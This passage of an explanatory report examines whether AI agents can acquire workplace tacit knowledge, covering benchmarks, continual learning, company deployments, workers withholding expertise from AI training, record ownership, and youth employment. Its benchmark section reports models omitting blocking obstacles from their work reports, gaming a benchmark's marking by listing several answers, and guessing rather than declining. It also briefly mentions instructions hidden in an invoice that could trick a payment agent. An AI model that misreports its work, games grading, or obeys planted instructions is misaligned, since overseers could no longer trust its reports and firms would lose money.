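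APEX-Accounting is probably the closest of these tests to the clerk's job. It has 100 tasks that use accounting software, spreadsheets and PDFs, and Gemini 4 Argon has the highest score, 71.5 per cent. The best result on Harvey LAB, a set of 1,749 legal tasks written by attorneys, is only 27.4 per cent.

### Is learning on the job the missing ability?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) that people are useful at work more because they build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements as they practise than because of their raw intelligence. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast, on tasks such as tidying transcripts and picking out clips, and rated them five out of ten. A new employee might start no better but would improve with feedback, whereas the models did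 not.

Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes become. Patel's point is about continual learning, which is an AI system's ability to make lasting improvements from its own experience after deployment.

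Others describe the problem as a lack of context. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's complaint that agents "don't ask humans, lack the right context, and try to one-shot everything". It also cites Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, who thinks the main obstacle is knowledge that exists only in people's heads. This is a slightly different diagnosis, because if Ng is right, an agent that could not learn at all would still do well once somebody told it enough of that knowledge.

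An experiment at Anthropic illustrates Patel's point. For about a month in 2025, a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, choosing stock, setting prices and dealing with customers. *Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the shop lost money, partly because customers talked the model into discounts. When an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers worked at Anthropic and so qualified for the staff discount, the model announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days. Someone who had run a shop for eleven years would not have needed a second reminder. In a second phase later that year, the shop mostly stopped losing money. It had newer models by then, but also better tools and a rule that costs must be checked before quoting a price. As at the car plant that Levitt and colleagues studied, some of the learning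 had gone into the system around the worker.

The saxophone is an awkward example for office work because playing one is somatic knowledge in Collins's sense. Some office knowledge can be passed on in a note, such as "this haulier bills twice". Patel's argument applies better to judging odd-looking invoices, which the clerk improved at over several years without being able to say what had changed.

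Models can also learn a good deal within a single session. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of small interactive games without instructions. The player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trial and error. At launch, people could solve all of the games, while the leading models scored under 1 per cent. In September OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that its model of that name had scored 99.9 per cent. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) reports that in November ARC Prize verified two scores for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra: 100 per cent with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent with the standard one.

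These results challenge any argument from the spring of 2026 that language models cannot work out an unfamiliar situation by exploring it. They show less about continual learning, because a game responds to each move at once, whereas the clerk may wait months to hear about a fraud. The model would also have to learn the same game again the next day unless something carried the knowledge over.

### Long context, notes and retraining

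The simplest way to carry knowledge over is to show the model everything each time. An agent that could read all the clerk's emails every morning would not need to remember them. Models have become good at reading long texts. Claude Fable 5.1 correctly answers 87.5 per cent of the questions in a test that supplies about 100,000 tokens of documents per question and requires combining information from several documents.

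Acting on a large body of documents is harder than answering questions about one. In τ³-Banking, an agent handles customer support for a financial company with 700 interconnected policy documents, and the best model completes 59.8 per cent of the tasks. Zhong and colleagues found that agents often missed the key information in large files, or found it and then lost track of it later in a long task. Eleven years of emails would be far longer than 100,000 tokens and would still leave out what was said in phone calls.

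The second remedy is written memory, in which the agent keeps notes and reads them later. Until recently, an agent that filled its context window usually had to summarise its work and continue from the summary. Patel complained that Anthropic's coding agent would undo an improvement they had worked hard on together, because the summary had left out the reason for it. OpenAI acknowledged in the launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra that each summary could lose details such as why a fix had failed. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the model can now keep notes across context windows and search its earlier messages when the notes leave something out. This addresses Patel's example fairly directly, at least in programming, where most of what matters is already text.

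It is less certain whether notes help on the next job. Written skills can raise an agent's pass rate a great deal, but they do so less reliably when agents write them from their own experience. Zhong and colleagues had agents do ten web page building tasks, turned the records and a judge's feedback into a skill, and tested it on five new tasks. Scores rose by 0.07 on average when GPT-5.5 wrote the skill, but fell by 0.09 when the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote it. With only five test tasks, these averages could easily shift, but they suggest that some models are better than others at drawing the right lesson from experience. Like the clerk's interview answers, notes can contain only what someone managed to put into words.

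Retraining on experience avoids that limit because it changes the model itself. The firm could fine-tune the model every week on the clerk's corrections, and it might pick up clues that neither of them could name. Something like this already works where feedback is fast and plentiful. In September 2025, the maker of the coding tool Cursor said it was retraining its model for suggesting the next few lines of code several times a day, based on which suggestions programmers accepted. The new version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate.

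Cursor could learn from hundreds of millions of suggestions a day, but a building firm might produce only a few dozen corrections a week, some of them wrong. Training on so few examples can make a model worse at things it could already do. The 2026 evidence for retraining is mostly about general habits that a developer can teach in advance. Trinh and colleagues, for example, trained a fairly small model to ask for help at the right moments, and what it learned from database questions carried over to software engineering, and vice versa. A more convincing test of Patel's argument would keep an agent in one office job for six months, retrain it on what happened there, and compare it with a person who started the same day. There seems to be no public test like that.

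### Do agents notice what they do not know?

A new clerk who can't find a delivery record will ask someone. An agent that guesses instead may do more damage than one that knows less but asks. HiL-Bench tests whether agents ask by removing information from tasks that models could otherwise do. Each of its 300 programming and database tasks has three to five gaps. For example, a question about "quick pit stops" in motor racing doesn't define "quick". The agent can question a simulated colleague, who answers only questions about the gaps. The tasks are practically impossible without those answers.

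When Trinh and colleagues supplied all the missing information at the start, the four models they tested solved between 75 and 89 per cent of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When the models had to decide for themselves whether to ask, they solved 4 to 24 per cent. OpenAI's models mostly went ahead without asking, while Gemini 3.1 Pro asked more on the database tasks, but often about the wrong things. To penalise both habits, the test combines precision *P*, the share of questions that were relevant, with recall *R*, the share of gaps that the agent asked about:

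Ask-F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Few managers would want to work with an agent that asks fifty questions to find four of five gaps. Its recall is 80 per cent but its precision is 8 per cent, so its F1 score, which combines the two, is 14.5 per cent.

Most gaps showed up only after the work began. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 per cent of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but about 11 per cent when it saw only the request. This is a good reason to distrust an agent that asks all its questions at the start, and the same would be true of an invoice clerk.

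These results are from April 2026, and agents have improved a lot since then. On the current leaderboard in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the scores, apparently pass rates, are 79.7 for Muse Wonder 1.0 and 77.3 for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with 9.7 for GPT-5.4, one of the original four. Part of the rise may come from changes in how Scale Labs runs the test, because Claude Opus 4.6's score has gone from 24 to 38.3. The rise is too large for such changes to explain all of it, and the rest fits the finding that models can be trained to ask. But the simulated colleague in the test always knows the answer, and a firm whose clerk has left has no such person to ask.

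Other evidence from the autumn is less encouraging. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it guessed instead of declining to answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) puts this rate at 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. The firm's October tests found 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. So a developer can evidently build a strong model that rarely guesses. This seems to be a different ability from asking good questions, however. Gemini 4 Carbon guesses much less than Opus 5.5 but scores lower on HiL-Bench (50.3 against 59.0), although the two tests used different settings.

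OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests, the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out of their reports an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Suppose an agent in an accounts department can't open a delivery record, approves the invoice based on the order alone and reports that it has finished. The manager has no reason to check. Extra instructions in Codex made such omissions much rarer, and the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, so the problem looks treatable.

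Some models deal with uncertainty by giving several answers. In July Mercor discovered that models were raising their APEX-Agents scores by giving several answers to questions that had only one, because the marking scheme checked only whether the right answer was included. When Bennett and colleagues changed the marking, some older models lost more than 20 per cent of their score, but newer ones mostly lost nothing. A list of possible answers shows the reader that something is unclear, but the reader still has to judge which one is right.

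### What companies have found

In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an AI assistant had handled two thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost, that this had lowered quality, and that it was hiring people again so that customers could always reach a person. Klarna kept the assistant, so the change was closer to a correction of how far to automate than to a failed attempt at automation, though news stories often present it as a failure.

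Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision more completely. In July 2025 it said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because a voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The staff union said calls were rising and managers were offering overtime and answering phones themselves. In August the bank apologised, admitted the jobs had not been redundant and let the staff stay.

Air Canada's chatbot told a customer in 2022 that he could buy a ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy, on another page of the same website, did not allow this. When he claimed the discount, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars.

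These cases are hard to compare with the benchmarks because the systems were older and companies rarely publish enough detail. Trinh and colleagues cite a report that over 90 per cent of company pilots of AI agents fail, and they think a major cause is agents guessing without saying so. But pilots can also fail because the budget ran out or nobody used the software, so the overall failure rate does little to show a firm what went wrong.

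Agents sometimes fail because they lack knowledge, as with the hidden promise in Era by Eon and the finance tasks that depended on one start-up's conventions. They can also fail after making the right decision. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* describes 516 support tasks in which a correct decision fails if the agent records it with a non-standard value in one of the fields, an error that one line of instruction would prevent.

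Weak capability explains most failures on the Remote Labor Index, and probably the shop's invented discounts too. Klarna's lower quality could have come from weak capability or from missing knowledge. If its assistant couldn't handle unusual complaints, a newer model might, but if experienced staff knew about exceptions that nobody had written down, a newer model would have the same trouble. Either cause could also explain the lower ratings in Alibaba's trial of a system that handled chats itself. The bank's managers instead misjudged how much work was left for people to do.

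Problems of access and liability remain even when the agent is good enough. Air Canada had the correct policy in writing but still had to pay, because a company is responsible for what its software tells customers. GDPval leaves out work with personal data and in-house software because such work is hard to put in a public test. A firm may hesitate to give an agent access to that data and software for much the same reasons. The building firm's clerk can move money out of its bank account. If instructions hidden in an invoice tricked an agent with the same power, the firm would probably bear the loss, not the agent's developer. The firm could have the agent prepare every payment and a person release the money, but that person would need enough experience to spot a bad invoice that the agent had missed.

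## Will workers hand over what they know?

Before an agent can prepare the building firm's payments properly, somebody has to tell it about the haulier, and the clerk may not want to. The sellers whom Sandvik and colleagues paired up shared their methods willingly, but they rarely lost anything by helping a colleague, whereas the clerk would be helping a system that might take over her job.

She could hold back without anyone noticing, by phoning the foreman instead of emailing him or by correcting the agent without telling it why. The economists Zoë Cullen, Danielle Li and Shengwu Li use the term "knowledge supply" for the part of a worker's know-how that ends up in records, where an employer could use it to train AI. Workers partly control this supply even when the employer owns every record.

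### Copied colleagues and recorded keystrokes

In late March 2026 Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old in Shanghai, released colleague.skill, a program that turns a colleague's chats and documents into an agent skill. Caixin's *How AI Is Mining Worker Data to Reshape the Labor Market* (2026) reports that he wanted to preserve his team's institutional memory, and that nearly 15,000 GitHub users starred the project within days. According to the *South China Morning Post*, he built it on a whim in under four hours, for when "your colleague quit, leaving behind a mountain of unmaintained docs". It spread as a meme among young Chinese workers already worried about their jobs.

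Within a week Deng Xiaoxian, a developer with a legal background, had released a tool called anti-distillation.skill. (Distillation normally means training one AI model on another's output, but people had begun to use the word for copying workers.) An employee whose manager asks for material to train AI can run documents through Deng's tool first. It replaces the main insights with "correct but useless nonsense" and keeps the real version in a private backup. The clerk's note about the haulier might become "check haulage invoices carefully", which is true but wouldn't help anyone catch an error. The tool drew more than 4 million views in four days, according to Global Neighbours' *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry On Working*. Another developer's tool, keep-a-hand.skill, helps people decide which knowledge to keep back and which standard procedures they can safely give up.

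China Services Info's *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* reports that some companies now require employees to submit skills. It also describes how employees who write more detailed weekly reports become easier to replace, which gives them a reason to leave things out. Deng calls this unfair. It is also bad for the firm, which has long depended on such employees to keep its manuals up to date.

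In spring 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook, introduced software that records employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, without their having to submit anything. *When workers become 'skills'* (Qian and Yu, 2026) cites Reuters as reporting that the purpose was to train AI systems and build autonomous agents. According to Caixin, some employees called the programme an "employee data extraction factory", and the company was making mass layoffs at the time. Recordings like these are harder to sabotage than a document, because an employee would have to change how she works.

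These episodes show that many people dislike the idea, but views and stars do not measure how many workers hid anything. In September, *Employees Conceal Their Expertise To Ward Off AI Replacement* (Michelle, 2026) reported that workers were withholding expertise even from colleagues, for fear that companies would use it to train AI. If that is common, firms may also be losing some of the knowledge that workers normally pass to each other. But workers kept secrets long before AI, as the laser builders did. A news report can't show how much AI has added to this secrecy, and experiments are better suited to measuring it.

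### What people do when they learn where the records go

For *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) surveyed 1,039 full-time American workers in early 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer questionnaires. They asked about expertise that went beyond the employer's manuals, training material and other records and would be lost if the worker left. In areas such as dealing with clients, project management and data analysis, more than 80 per cent said they had some such expertise, and at least 40 per cent said they had a lot. About 60 per cent had work-related information in personal emails or chats, and about as many had some in prompts they had typed into AI tools on personal accounts.

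People probably overrate how much their employer would miss them, so these figures may be too high. They also combine knowledge a worker could write down in a minute with knowledge nobody could explain. Still, they suggest a lot of useful knowledge is missing from the records that firms would train AI on.

Each participant then watched one of two short videos. Both showed AI dealing with customers, filing expense reports and making slides, but only one included an explanation that AI can learn these tasks from recordings of employees at work. The researchers assigned the videos at random, so any later difference between the groups should come from that explanation.

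People who saw the explanation became less willing to share what they knew. Their average score across five kinds of refusal, such as refusing to document work in detail or to accept more monitoring, was 35 per cent higher than the other group's. Only one of the five differences was statistically significant on its own at the 5 per cent level. Those who saw the explanation were also more likely to say they would slow down or avoid monitored systems, but that difference could have been due to chance.

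People may not do at work what they say they would do in a survey, so Cullen and colleagues also tested a choice with real consequences. Their participants are paid to answer surveys, and companies are building AI systems that answer surveys in place of people. In the 2025 version, the researchers asked participants for permission to train such a system on the answers they had just given. Almost everyone agreed, and the video lowered agreement by only about 3 per cent.

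A later version found a much larger effect. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* describes a March 2026 draft that includes a new experiment on 971 people from the same website. This time the researchers offered a $10 bonus for the right to use a person's past survey data. Among people who had seen the video about AI training, 41 per cent refused, compared with 25 per cent of the others. Those who had seen the video were also less willing to take part in future surveys at their existing rate of pay.

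Refusing meant giving up $10, so this is better evidence than a stated intention. But 59 per cent of the people who had just learned what their data might be used for sold it anyway, which shows the limits of withholding. Surveys were only a side job for them. The clerk has more to lose by handing over what she knows, though her manager can insist that she does.

### Would you rather teach a person?

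Some of this reluctance might apply to sharing knowledge with anyone. To isolate the part specific to AI, *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people as recipients of the same knowledge. The 61 participants were college-educated professionals in management, sales, human resources and marketing.

Each participant handled a simulated case from their own field, such as an employee's confidential complaint or a customer demanding a large discount. They explained their reasoning and answered questions from two simulated coworkers. A language model turned all this into a draft skill, which the participant could correct. Participants then decided whether an organisation could keep the material for reuse. The researchers had told a random half of them that human professionals would use it, and the other half that AI systems would.

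Thirty of the 31 people in the human group agreed (96.8 per cent), compared with 23 of the 30 in the AI group (76.7 per cent). The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.026), but the sample was so small that one more yes in the AI group would have raised *p* to about 0.053, above the usual threshold. No real employer was involved, so nobody's job was at risk, though participants made broadly similar choices about an actual public repository.

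Sixteen people in the human group mentioned helping others as a reason, compared with eight in the AI group. Five in the AI group mentioned the fear of being replaced, compared with one in the human group. People in both groups worried that others might use their knowledge out of context, and were most reluctant to release their conversations, which could contain personal details.

In both this experiment and the $10 one, the prospect of AI use lowered agreement by 16 to 20 percentage points, but most people still agreed. Neither experiment shows whether the people who refused had the most valuable knowledge. This matters because a firm that relies on one very good clerk needs that clerk to agree, while a firm with forty average clerks can do without a few of them.

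### A bargain over two periods

Cullen and colleagues built a model to explain why a worker might withhold knowledge. It follows one firm and its workers over two periods. In each period, the firm bargains with every worker over a wage, and the worker then decides how much knowledge to contribute. The firm can't make the wage depend on that contribution, because it doesn't know what the worker knows. The two sides also can't settle the second period's wage in advance.

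Between the periods, the firm uses the records to train an AI system. If bargaining then fails, the system can fill the worker's post. Suppose the worker produces θ, the AI would produce α in the same post, and the worker's bargaining power γ (a number between 0 and 1) determines her share of the gain from an agreement. Her wage in the second period is

*w*<sub>2</sub> = γ × max(θ − α, 0).

Without AI, α is zero and she earns γθ. The more she reveals in the first period, the larger α becomes and the less she earns in the second. She has to weigh this loss against the cost of hiding what she knows. That cost may be large, because a worker who hides things from an AI assistant may have to stop using it. Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expertise capture in workplace AI* that this can mean abandoning the tools that are used to organise the work.

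If hiding knowledge is easy, the firm can lose too. In the most extreme case, hiding takes no effort, everything a worker reveals improves the AI, and the AI never becomes better than the workers. Workers then contribute nothing in the first period, so the firm gets neither output nor a useful AI, and the workers earn no wages until the second period. Everyone would have been better off if the firm had credibly promised not to train on its employees' work.

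Workers also gain less from hiding what they know as their colleagues share more. If colleagues have already taught the AI most of what it needs, a worker who stays silent protects very little of her wage. Once a few people start sharing, the rest can therefore quickly follow.

### Two clerks with the same records

Many workers would like to own the records of their work and sell them. In their first survey, Cullen and colleagues asked about ownership only among people who had seen the video about AI training. About 70 per cent supported individual ownership according to the paper's text, or 64 per cent according to a more detailed breakdown, compared with 46 per cent for collective ownership. But in the paper's model, individual ownership can leave workers worse off than if the AI did not exist.

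Suppose the building firm has two equally good clerks, Ana and Ben. Each produces 100 per period, and the firm and clerk split the gains from any agreement evenly, so without AI each clerk earns 50. Either clerk's records would be enough to train an AI that produces 120 in either job, and adding the other clerk's records would not improve it.

If the firm owns the records and the clerks hide nothing, then in the second period the AI can produce 120 in both posts without the clerks, and their wage falls from 50 to zero.

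Now suppose each clerk owns their own records. Ana threatens to withdraw hers unless the firm pays. The firm can train the AI on Ben's instead and still get 120, so it has no reason to pay her. The same is true if Ben makes the threat. Neither clerk can charge anything for their records in the second period, and their wages are still zero.

They get something back in the first period. If the firm employed only Ana in that period, it would have only her records, and she could demand 70 in the second. Employing Ben as well saves the firm that 70 and adds the 100 he produces. He gets half of this 170, or 85, and by the same reasoning so does Ana. Each therefore earns 85 over the two periods, still less than the 100 they would earn without AI.

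If the two clerks bargain together, they can withdraw both sets of records at once. With neither clerks nor AI, the firm would produce nothing. An agreement is worth 240 in the second period, so the clerks get 120 between them, or 60 each.

| Who controls the records | Each clerk, period 1 | Each clerk, period 2 | Each clerk, total | The firm, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
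| The firm, if the clerks hide nothing | 50 | 0 | 50 | 340 |
| Each clerk separately | 85 | 0 | 85 | 270 |
| The clerks together | 50 | 60 | 110 | 220 |

With three or more such clerks, individual ownership is even worse for them. The firm would still have a spare set of records if it left one clerk out, so the extra pay in the first period disappears and each clerk ends up with 50. Cullen and colleagues prove that with at least three identical workers whose records are perfect substitutes, every worker is worse off than without AI, even if the workers have all the bargaining power.

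Collective ownership avoids the problem because one worker's records can no longer weaken another's position. But it would be harder to achieve than in the model, where the workers' group never argues about how to divide the money, although the best clerk's records may be worth far more than the worst one's. The model also includes only one firm. If a software company sold an invoice agent that it had trained at other businesses, Ana and Ben could withdraw their records together and the firm might be barely affected. A group would then need to cover most of the trade, as unions in film and television try to do.

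Perfect substitutes are also an extreme case. Ana and Ben probably have much the same idea of what a suspicious invoice looks like. But if only Ana knows about the haulier, Ben's records can't replace hers on that point, and she could charge for that knowledge. Individual ownership therefore seems better suited to local knowledge that one person holds, and collective ownership to skills that many people in a trade share.

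### Experts who sell anyway

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, doubt that experts can withhold what they know for long. In their model, the stock of knowledge that machines can use grows through ordinary research and through what they call tacit extraction. Tacit extraction equals β*T*, where *T* is the time that experts spend steering and checking AI and β is the rate at which systems capture what the experts do.

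When an expert corrects an AI's mistake, the correction becomes an example that the next version can learn from. Experts are valuable mainly because they can handle unusual cases, so teaching the AI to handle those cases gradually makes the experts less valuable. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Codifier's Curse".

Experts as a group would do better to refuse to hand over what they know. But few have experience that nobody else has, so if one refuses, the buyer can go to another. Each expert therefore has a reason to take the high pay on offer before their judgement loses its value. Catalini and colleagues conclude that the automation of experts will proceed "inevitably", but they derive this from theory and do not test it.

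There is a large market for expert-made training data. Mercor, the company behind APEX-Agents, recruits professionals such as lawyers, doctors and bankers to write tasks and mark answers for AI developers. In October 2025 it said it was paying more than 30,000 contractors over $1.5 million a day, at an average of more than $85 an hour. That is about $50 a day each, so for most of them it must have been occasional work. These figures suggest that many professionals are willing to teach machines.

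Some people who make training data are in a weaker position. A study by the American union CWA, based on a survey of 160 US data workers and 15 interviews, describes people who work for big technology companies through complex networks of contractors. Workers who don't deal directly with the company that uses their data would find it hard to bargain over what the data is worth.

AI may also make more workers interchangeable. UCLA Anderson Review describes an analysis of nearly 50,000 Upwork freelancers between 2021 and early 2026. The analysis suggests that people with stronger credentials may lose part of their advantage when less experienced competitors can use AI. If so, more people would be in Ana and Ben's position.

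Even so, "inevitably" is too strong. A developer can hire any of thousands of accountants to explain how to check an invoice, but no accountant outside the building firm can tell it about the haulier. Contractors who sell their judgement are also usually training a system for someone other than their own employer, which probably feels less dangerous. The market shows that people will sell general professional skill, but it is much weaker evidence that they will hand over what they know from eleven years at one company.

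Withholding general skill may not protect experts for long, because a model can sometimes learn without them, as AlphaZero did. The clerk's private knowledge gives her a stronger position than her general skill does, but a firm will pay only so much to learn about one haulier.

### Who owns the records, and can a worker take them back?

American law mostly favours the employer. Under the "work for hire" doctrine, a firm owns the copyright in what its employees produce as part of their jobs. Cullen and colleagues note that this doctrine was developed for products such as reports and designs, long before anyone thought of recording how an employee made them. State privacy laws often leave out data that people create at work. Many workers accept this. In the group that saw the video without the explanation of AI training, half agreed that paying wages gives the employer the right to recordings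 and documentation of their work, and 14 per cent disagreed.

Chinese law gives workers a few more arguments. Caixin reports that a former video editor found her old company using a clone of her voice in advertisements. A recognisable imitation of someone's voice or style may infringe their rights under China's Civil Code, and employers can collect personal data only where personnel management requires it. According to Caixin, the main obstacle is proof, since employees can rarely show that a company trained a model on their own data.

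These rules help most when the AI resembles an identifiable person, and an agent that has learned which invoices to question doesn't. Qian and Yu argue that data protection law and copyright are both a poor fit for such knowledge, since it is neither purely personal information nor a finished work.

A right to withdraw may also be impossible to carry out. Ekelhart and colleagues follow what could happen to a single correction by a customer-support worker, who replaces the AI's reply with one that makes an exception for a customer in hardship:

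1. The system stores both replies in a log, with the worker's name.
2. A quality team turns the correction into an approved example, which the assistant can look up when a similar case comes in.
3. Developers fine-tune the assistant to prefer the corrected reply to the original.
4. They build the result into the next version of the assistant.

At the start, anyone with access could find the correction and delete it. By the third step, its influence has spread through the numbers inside the model, mixed with the influence of everyone else's contributions. Deleting the log entry would not change the model, and Ekelhart and colleagues judge that current methods for removing the influence of specific data from a trained model are not a realistic way to take out one person's contribution. The reliable alternative is to retrain the model without her data, which is expensive and requires the firm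 to have recorded whose data was whose.

This is a particular problem for individual ownership. In Cullen and colleagues' model, a worker who can't agree a price in the second period takes her records out of the AI. A real firm could easily do that with a skill file by deleting the line about the haulier, although her manager would already have read it. With a trained model, the worker would need to agree the terms before training began. Ekelhart and colleagues recommend recording who contributed each item when the system first stores it, keeping portable know-how separate from clients' secrets, and agreeing in advance what happens when someone leaves.

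Song's participants wanted to be able to correct, restrict or withdraw their contributions, which is difficult once a model has been trained on them. On a scale where 4 meant no change and 7 meant much more willing, the AI group rated this control 6.0 on average and the human group 5.3. One participant asked for permission that they could revoke at any time. A firm that promises this should probably keep its experts' contributions in skill files and out of the training data.

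Some unions have negotiated terms in advance. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement stops studios from using AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA secured requirements for consent and payment for digital replicas of performers. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) cites both as examples of collective bargaining turning general rights into rules workers can enforce.

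But the writers' agreement left open whether studios may train models on writers' work, as *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out. That is the issue closest to the clerk's. Such agreements also cover only a minority of workers. Actors and writers have strong unions and make things the public recognises, while invoice clerks usually have neither advantage.

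### Paying people with credit

A firm might not need to give workers ownership if it could make sharing help their careers. Song's AI group said credit would make them considerably more willing to contribute, averaging 6.1 on the same scale, compared with 5.0 in the human group. But some of them wanted to stay anonymous, and credit matters little to someone who expects to lose their job.

A large consulting firm is now testing this on its own staff. It invited around 5,000 employees in roughly 300 teams to create AI agents trained on their own knowledge, according to the trial's public registration, *Creating AI Coworkers* (Cullen and Perez-Truglia, 2026). In a random half of the teams, employees can earn recognition and better promotion prospects for the agents they create, and they get intellectual property that they can take with them if they leave. The other teams are not told that these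 incentives exist.

The trial also varies competition between colleagues. The firm tells a random half of the employees that it may combine similar agents, and that those eligible for credit would then share it according to their contributions. It tells the rest that it will keep the agents separate, so they will compete to have the best one.

The main outcome is whether people sign up. In the survey, participants also say whether their decision would depend on how many similar coworkers create an agent. If Catalini and colleagues are right, people should become more willing once they expect their colleagues to create one, because refusing would no longer protect them. The answers could also show whether a few volunteers are enough to end everyone else's resistance.

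The invitations went out from July to early August 2026, and the trial is due to end in July 2027. Cullen and Perez-Truglia have not yet reported results. They expected only 10 to 20 per cent of the employees, or 500 to 1,000 people, to answer the survey. The employees most opposed to training an AI coworker may be among those who don't reply.

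## What has happened to experienced workers and beginners so far?

Once an agent can do much of the clerk's job, the building firm could dismiss her, or keep her and not hire the assistant it otherwise would have. American payroll records show few signs so far that experienced office workers are losing their jobs, but companies have hired fewer young people into the occupations most exposed to AI.

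### The gap among young workers

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with over 26 million American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of these firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups using Eloundou and colleagues' exposure ratings, then compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

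Between 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest. The same calculation gave 15 per cent in July 2025.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. In the two most exposed groups, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 per cent. Total employment at these firms rose by 6 per cent, and by 4 per cent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there is no sign of general job loss.

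The gap among young workers comes from hiring. After 2022, young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. But hiring of young people in the most exposed occupations fell behind. Base pay in the two groups hardly diverged.

The losses are also concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 10 percentage points more in occupations where automation use was one standard deviation higher. The gap was about 4 points for those aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for the oldest workers. Occupations where people mostly use Claude to help with their work show no such decline.

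### Codified and tacit occupations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which young people bring from college, and complements the tacit knowledge that older workers have built up through practice. To test this, they had a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, read descriptions of 7,514 job titles. It scored each from 1 to 10 for how much the job relies on codified knowledge, and separately for tacit knowledge. The researchers averaged the scores by occupation and classed each occupation as high or low on both. (The paper's main text describes a different measure, based mostly on the schooling, experience and training a job requires, so it isn't entirely clear which one lies behind each result.)

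Employment of the youngest workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, while employment of older workers grew faster in occupations that rely heavily on tacit knowledge. The result for tacit knowledge remains statistically significant after controlling for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees, but the result for codified knowledge does not.

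This evidence only weakly supports the idea that tacit knowledge protects older workers. The scores describe occupations, so they can't show whether a 50-year-old accountant knows something that a 23-year-old accountant doesn't. The comparison also doesn't separate occupations by exposure to AI. The model's instructions list construction, machine repair and counselling as tacit fields, and older workers' employment in those fields may have grown for reasons unrelated to AI.

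Some of the labels are doubtful too. The instructions class medicine as codified, although Polanyi used reading X-rays as an example of tacit knowledge. They class customer service as tacit, yet customer support is one of the occupations where young people have lost ground. They also class checking and verifying information as codified, so this measure, like Schaal's, would probably miss the invoice clerk's judgement.

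### What a hiring freeze would do

A firm that stopped hiring but kept its staff would produce much the same age pattern, whatever its older workers knew. Suppose it has 25 workers of each age from 22 to 25, and ten of each age from 40 to 49. If it hires nobody for a year and nobody leaves, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks from 100 to 75, because 25 workers turn 26 and no one replaces them. The group aged 41 to 49 stays at 90, because ten workers turn 50 and ten turn 41.

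American firms have been slow both to hire and to fire since 2022. Higher Ed Dive reports that the economists Rodgers and Kassens attribute only about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to growing demand for AI skills. In *Class of 2026*, the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, blames a low hiring rate for young graduates' difficulties.

A general slowdown could hurt exposed occupations more because many of them require a degree. People enter those jobs at 22 or later, so firms have few younger employees who will age into the group. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap in occupations that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21. Both findings count against this explanation.

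The age of new hires is a better test, because a firm that cut hiring by the same proportion at every age would still hire the same share of juniors. At the ADP firms, the junior share of new hires fell more in occupations more exposed to AI. For each standard deviation of exposure, the drop between 2019 and 2025 was about 1.1 percentage points larger. But almost half of that difference was already there in 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much effect.

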